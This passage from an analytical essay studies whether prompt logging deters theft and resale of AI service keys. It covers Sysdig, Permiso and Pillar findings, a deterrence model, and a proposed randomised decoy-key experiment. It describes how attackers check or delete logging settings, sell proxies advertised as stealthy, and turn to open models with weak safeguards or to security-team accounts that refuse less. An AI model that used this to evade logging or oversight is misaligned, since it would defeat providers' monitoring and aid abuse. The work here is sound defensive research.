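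Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that in earlier attacks, some intruders checked whether logging was on for stolen credentials and avoided those where it was. Others never checked, so Sysdig could read their prompts. In more recent attacks, intruders deleted the logging settings.

About 95% of the recorded prompts were role-play, much of it sexual. One user, a student at a Russian university, wanted help with a diploma project on chatbots and included enough names for Sysdig to identify the university. People with more to hide are probably more likely to check for logging first, so logged prompts will overrepresent careless users.

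Sysdig also counted more than 85,000 requests over several months, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July 2024. An owner who checked the log once a day could have failed to notice that burst until it was over.

### The key that Permiso leaked

Permiso investigated several thefts of Bedrock access, and none of the affected clients had been recording prompts. That could be because thieves avoid accounts that keep logs, or because few customers turn logging on. If one Bedrock customer in 20 recorded prompts, there would be about a 60% chance that none of ten victims picked at random did.

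To see what thieves did with such keys, Permiso set up a decoy Amazon account with prompt logging on. On 25 June 2024, its researchers put the account's key in a file on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Strangers tried to use it within minutes. Over the next six weeks, attempts came from 12 networks, and at least one visitor checked the logging setting.

On 5 August one user's traffic rose sharply. Permiso counted more than 75,000 successful calls in two days, nearly all from a single address in Moldova. The user was running a role-playing chat service, and Permiso logged its customers' conversations in full. Almost all were sexual, and a few involved the exploitation of children. By Permiso's dates, the heavy use began six weeks after the leak, although Krebs on Security gives the impression that the chat service arrived within minutes.

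Logging didn't deter this key's heaviest user, who either hadn't checked for it or didn't care. The six quieter weeks are harder to interpret, because some visitors may have left when they saw that the log was on, while others may only have been testing whether the key worked so they could sell it.

AWS blocked the key's access to Bedrock about 35 hours after the surge began and about 42 days after the first misuse. Permiso told AWS and Anthropic what it had found in the prompts nine days later, so the log didn't end the misuse either.

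AWS said that its services had worked as designed and that the researchers had ignored basic security practice by publishing a key. It said it had automatically detected the exposed key and notified the researchers, who "opted not to take action", and had then restricted the account and stopped the abuse. Permiso's timeline supports much of this. The first warning arrived on the day of the leak, so an ordinary customer who acted on it would have avoided the August surge and most of the $3,500 bill.

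Ahl complained that the restrictions AWS first placed on the key did nothing to stop its use on Bedrock, and the timeline also supports him. The quarantine AWS applied on 1 August didn't cover Bedrock, and the surge came four days later. AWS added Bedrock to the quarantine on 2 October, the day before Permiso published its findings.

### When an attacker switches and when an attacker stops

In the simplest version of deterrence theory, a person either commits the offence or doesn't. Someone who has stolen a key to an AI service that logs its use can also switch to another service, which changes the choice they face.

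Suppose a thief would gain B from using the logged service, expects to be caught with probability p, and would lose S if caught. The logged service is then worth B − p × S to the thief. An unlogged alternative is worth A, after subtracting its price, its risks and the inconvenience of a weaker model. Giving up is worth zero. The thief chooses whichever of the three is worth most.

With B = 100, p = 0.2, S = 300 and A = 60, the logged service is worth 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 40 to the thief. The alternative is worth 60, so the thief switches. The owner of the logged account is better off, but the misuse continues.

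| Chance of being caught (p) | Value of the alternative (A) | Value of the logged service | What the thief does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 70 | Uses the logged service |
| 0.2 | 60 | 40 | Switches |
| 0.4 | 60 | −20 | Switches |
| 0.2 | Below 0 | 40 | Uses the logged service |
| 0.4 | Below 0 | −20 | Stops |

The thief leaves the logged service once p exceeds (B − A) ÷ S, which is 40 ÷ 300, or about 13%. Better detection beyond that point has no further effect, because the alternative is still worth 60 even if capture on the logged service is certain. Logging stops the misuse altogether only if the alternative isn't worth the trouble and p exceeds B ÷ S, or about 33%, so making a thief give up takes better detection than making one switch services.

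The thief still gets less by switching, 60 instead of 100. If the alternative is a weaker model that does less damage, the defenders gain a little. But they may also lose the record of the misuse that the first AI company would have kept.

The size of S probably explains much of the difference between thieves. A reseller with hundreds of stolen keys may lose only one of them if an owner notices the misuse. If S is 30 instead of 300, the logged service is worth 70 even when capture is certain, so the thief has no reason to leave or even to check the setting. The chat operator who used Permiso's key behaved as if S were small. S is much larger for an employee who would lose a job, so logging is more promising against insiders than against key thieves.

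These values are invented, and no one has measured them for a real attacker. The model also assumes that the attacker knows whether the service keeps a log.

### Cheap access under another name

The value of A depends on what alternatives are for sale, and the number of alternatives has grown since 2024. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes a proxy that sold 30 days of access for $30. In four and a half days, the proxy's customers used AI services that Sysdig valued at almost $50,000.

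The proxy's status page listed only one Amazon key, although about two thirds of the traffic went to Claude models through Amazon. Other keys may have been in use at other times, but a reseller evidently doesn't need many Amazon keys at once to serve a lot of customers. It could therefore easily avoid keys from accounts that keep logs.

Sysdig found that some of these sellers advertise modified versions of the proxy program as stealthy and as keeping customers' prompts private. Some operators also record failed logins to scare off people without a password, so at least a few thieves believe logging deters people.

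In January 2026 the security company Pillar published an account of a larger business. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, traced a chain with three stages:

- scanners searched the internet for AI servers that anyone could use without logging in;
- a second set of machines tested the servers, typically two to eight hours after they had appeared in public scan results;
- a marketplace resold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%.

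Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December and January, but not all of them were part of the resale business. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect AI models to files and databases.

Cohen and Fogel advise owners of public AI services to limit usage and monitor behaviour in order to be "less attractive than the next target". This is good advice for any single owner, but it describes displacement, in which the offender moves to a less protected target instead of stopping.

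Prices are even lower elsewhere. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a reseller offering a Chinese model at $0.053 per million input tokens, about 95% below the official price of $1.12. The figures come from a study by the security company Bitsight, which followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026.

People who buy stolen access to AI services don't necessarily escape logging. One hacking tool in Bitsight's study runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. The buyer enters the keys, a spending limit and a list of targets, and the keys' owners pay for the attacks. Unless an owner has zero data retention, the AI company can still record the prompts under the owner's name, as Anthropic could in the French-speaking activist's case.

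ReliaQuest, another security company, found a forum seller offering official accounts meant for verified security teams, at prices that started at $140 and rose to $600. These accounts have looser restrictions on hacking requests. They still run on the AI company's servers, where the company can keep logs, so the buyers apparently cared more about getting fewer refusals than about avoiding logs.

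In 2024, Sysdig reported that thieves were also selling access to people banned from an AI service and to users in countries under sanctions. A banned misuser can therefore move from an account in their own name to a stranger's, and the AI company then has to identify them again.

### Open models on private machines

Attackers can avoid AI companies' records by running a downloaded model themselves. Pogorelec reports that mentions of such models rose sharply on the forums Bitsight studied, and that members of Chinese- and Russian-language boards rank them by how readily they comply with requests. Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, calls this a major visibility gap for defenders.

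In July 2026, using open models instead still had clear drawbacks. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) quoted an expert who said hackers were more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models took considerable skill and computing power to run. But open models were catching up. Lawfare cited an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a free Chinese model, was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with leading American models released only a month or two earlier, although it was worse at finding and exploiting new weaknesses.

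By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. In the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, three staff members attribute the speed and low cost of these attacks to automated hacking programs, which attackers combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) adds an example from Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, with hardly any further instructions. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a weakness in a database. Loui said the safeguards on the older open models attackers use are easy to overcome.

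None of this shows that logging pushed attackers towards open models. The NCSC's explanation is cost and Loui's is weak safeguards, and an attacker might prefer an open model for either reason even if no AI company kept logs. The development matters more for the future effect of logging, because A rises as open models improve and the automated programs around them do more of the work.

However, attackers who leave a well-run AI service to avoid its logs may end up using one that is unreliable or badly protected. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, describes the criminal AI market as volatile and full of hype, with many short-lived or deceptive services. Sellers may also keep their own records. Pogorelec reports that a breach of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, exposed the email addresses and payment data of about 19,000 users earlier in 2026.

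An attacker who uses a private model still leaves traces in the victim's logs, but the victim has no AI company to ask who ordered the attack. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that current automated attack programs are noisy and easy to detect, though future ones may be stealthier.

### An experiment with matched keys

All of this evidence comes from attackers who tried a service, so it leaves out people who stayed away because they expected the service to keep logs. A decoy can record someone who checks the logging setting and leaves, but it can't show why that person left. The stolen key may not have given access to the model the thief wanted, or the thief may have found a better key.

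Permiso's decoy was a single key with logging on, and attackers used it to make 75,000 calls. Without similar keys that had logging off, nobody can tell whether logging reduced the misuse.

The cautious thieves may have avoided logged keys because they feared the keys were decoys. Most owners leave prompt logging off, so a thief who finds it on may suspect that the key belongs to a security researcher. If that is why the thieves stayed away, the effect could fade once logging became normal.

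A randomised experiment could answer much of this. Researchers would set up several hundred cloud accounts with the same models, permissions and spending limit, and turn on prompt logging in a random half. They would then leak every account's access key in the same kinds of places. Each key would let a thief look up the logging setting but not change it.

The researchers would count the calls in both groups using the general account log, which contains no prompts. They could then compare how many keys attracted heavy use, how soon it began and how long it lasted. They could also check whether visitors who looked up the setting were more likely to leave when logging was on.

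If thieves made heavy use of 60% of the unlogged keys and 40% of the logged ones, the researchers would need about 95 keys in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the shares were 60% and 50%, they would need about 385 per group. With a limit of $100 per key, the smaller experiment would cost at most $19,000 in AI use.

Planting that many decoys is feasible. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, reports that the security company Dragos put decoy links and credentials into about two million prompts between July and November. Strangers opened some of the links and used the Amazon credentials. Dragos was studying a different question, where text sent to AI services ends up, but a logging experiment would need far fewer decoys.

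AWS now cuts off Bedrock access when it quarantines an exposed key, so the researchers would need the cloud provider to delay that step equally for both groups. The provider should also keep its usual safety checks running on the keys with logging off, since some of Permiso's visitors wanted illegal material. Those checks wouldn't bias the comparison as long as the thieves couldn't see them.

A harder problem is that thieves may find several of the decoys and switch from logged keys to unlogged ones, which would exaggerate the effect of logging on total misuse. Suppose there are two groups of 100 keys, and each would attract 60 episodes of misuse if no keys were logged. If logging one group moves 30 of its episodes to the other, the logged keys attract 30 episodes and the unlogged keys 90. The logged group then has two thirds less misuse than the unlogged group, but the total is still 120.

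To separate these effects, the researchers could release the keys in batches, with logging on for every key in some randomly chosen months and for none in the others. If logging only moved thieves between decoys, the monthly totals would be about the same. A lower total in the logged months would show that some thieves had left the decoys, though they might have switched to other people's keys or to a model of their own.
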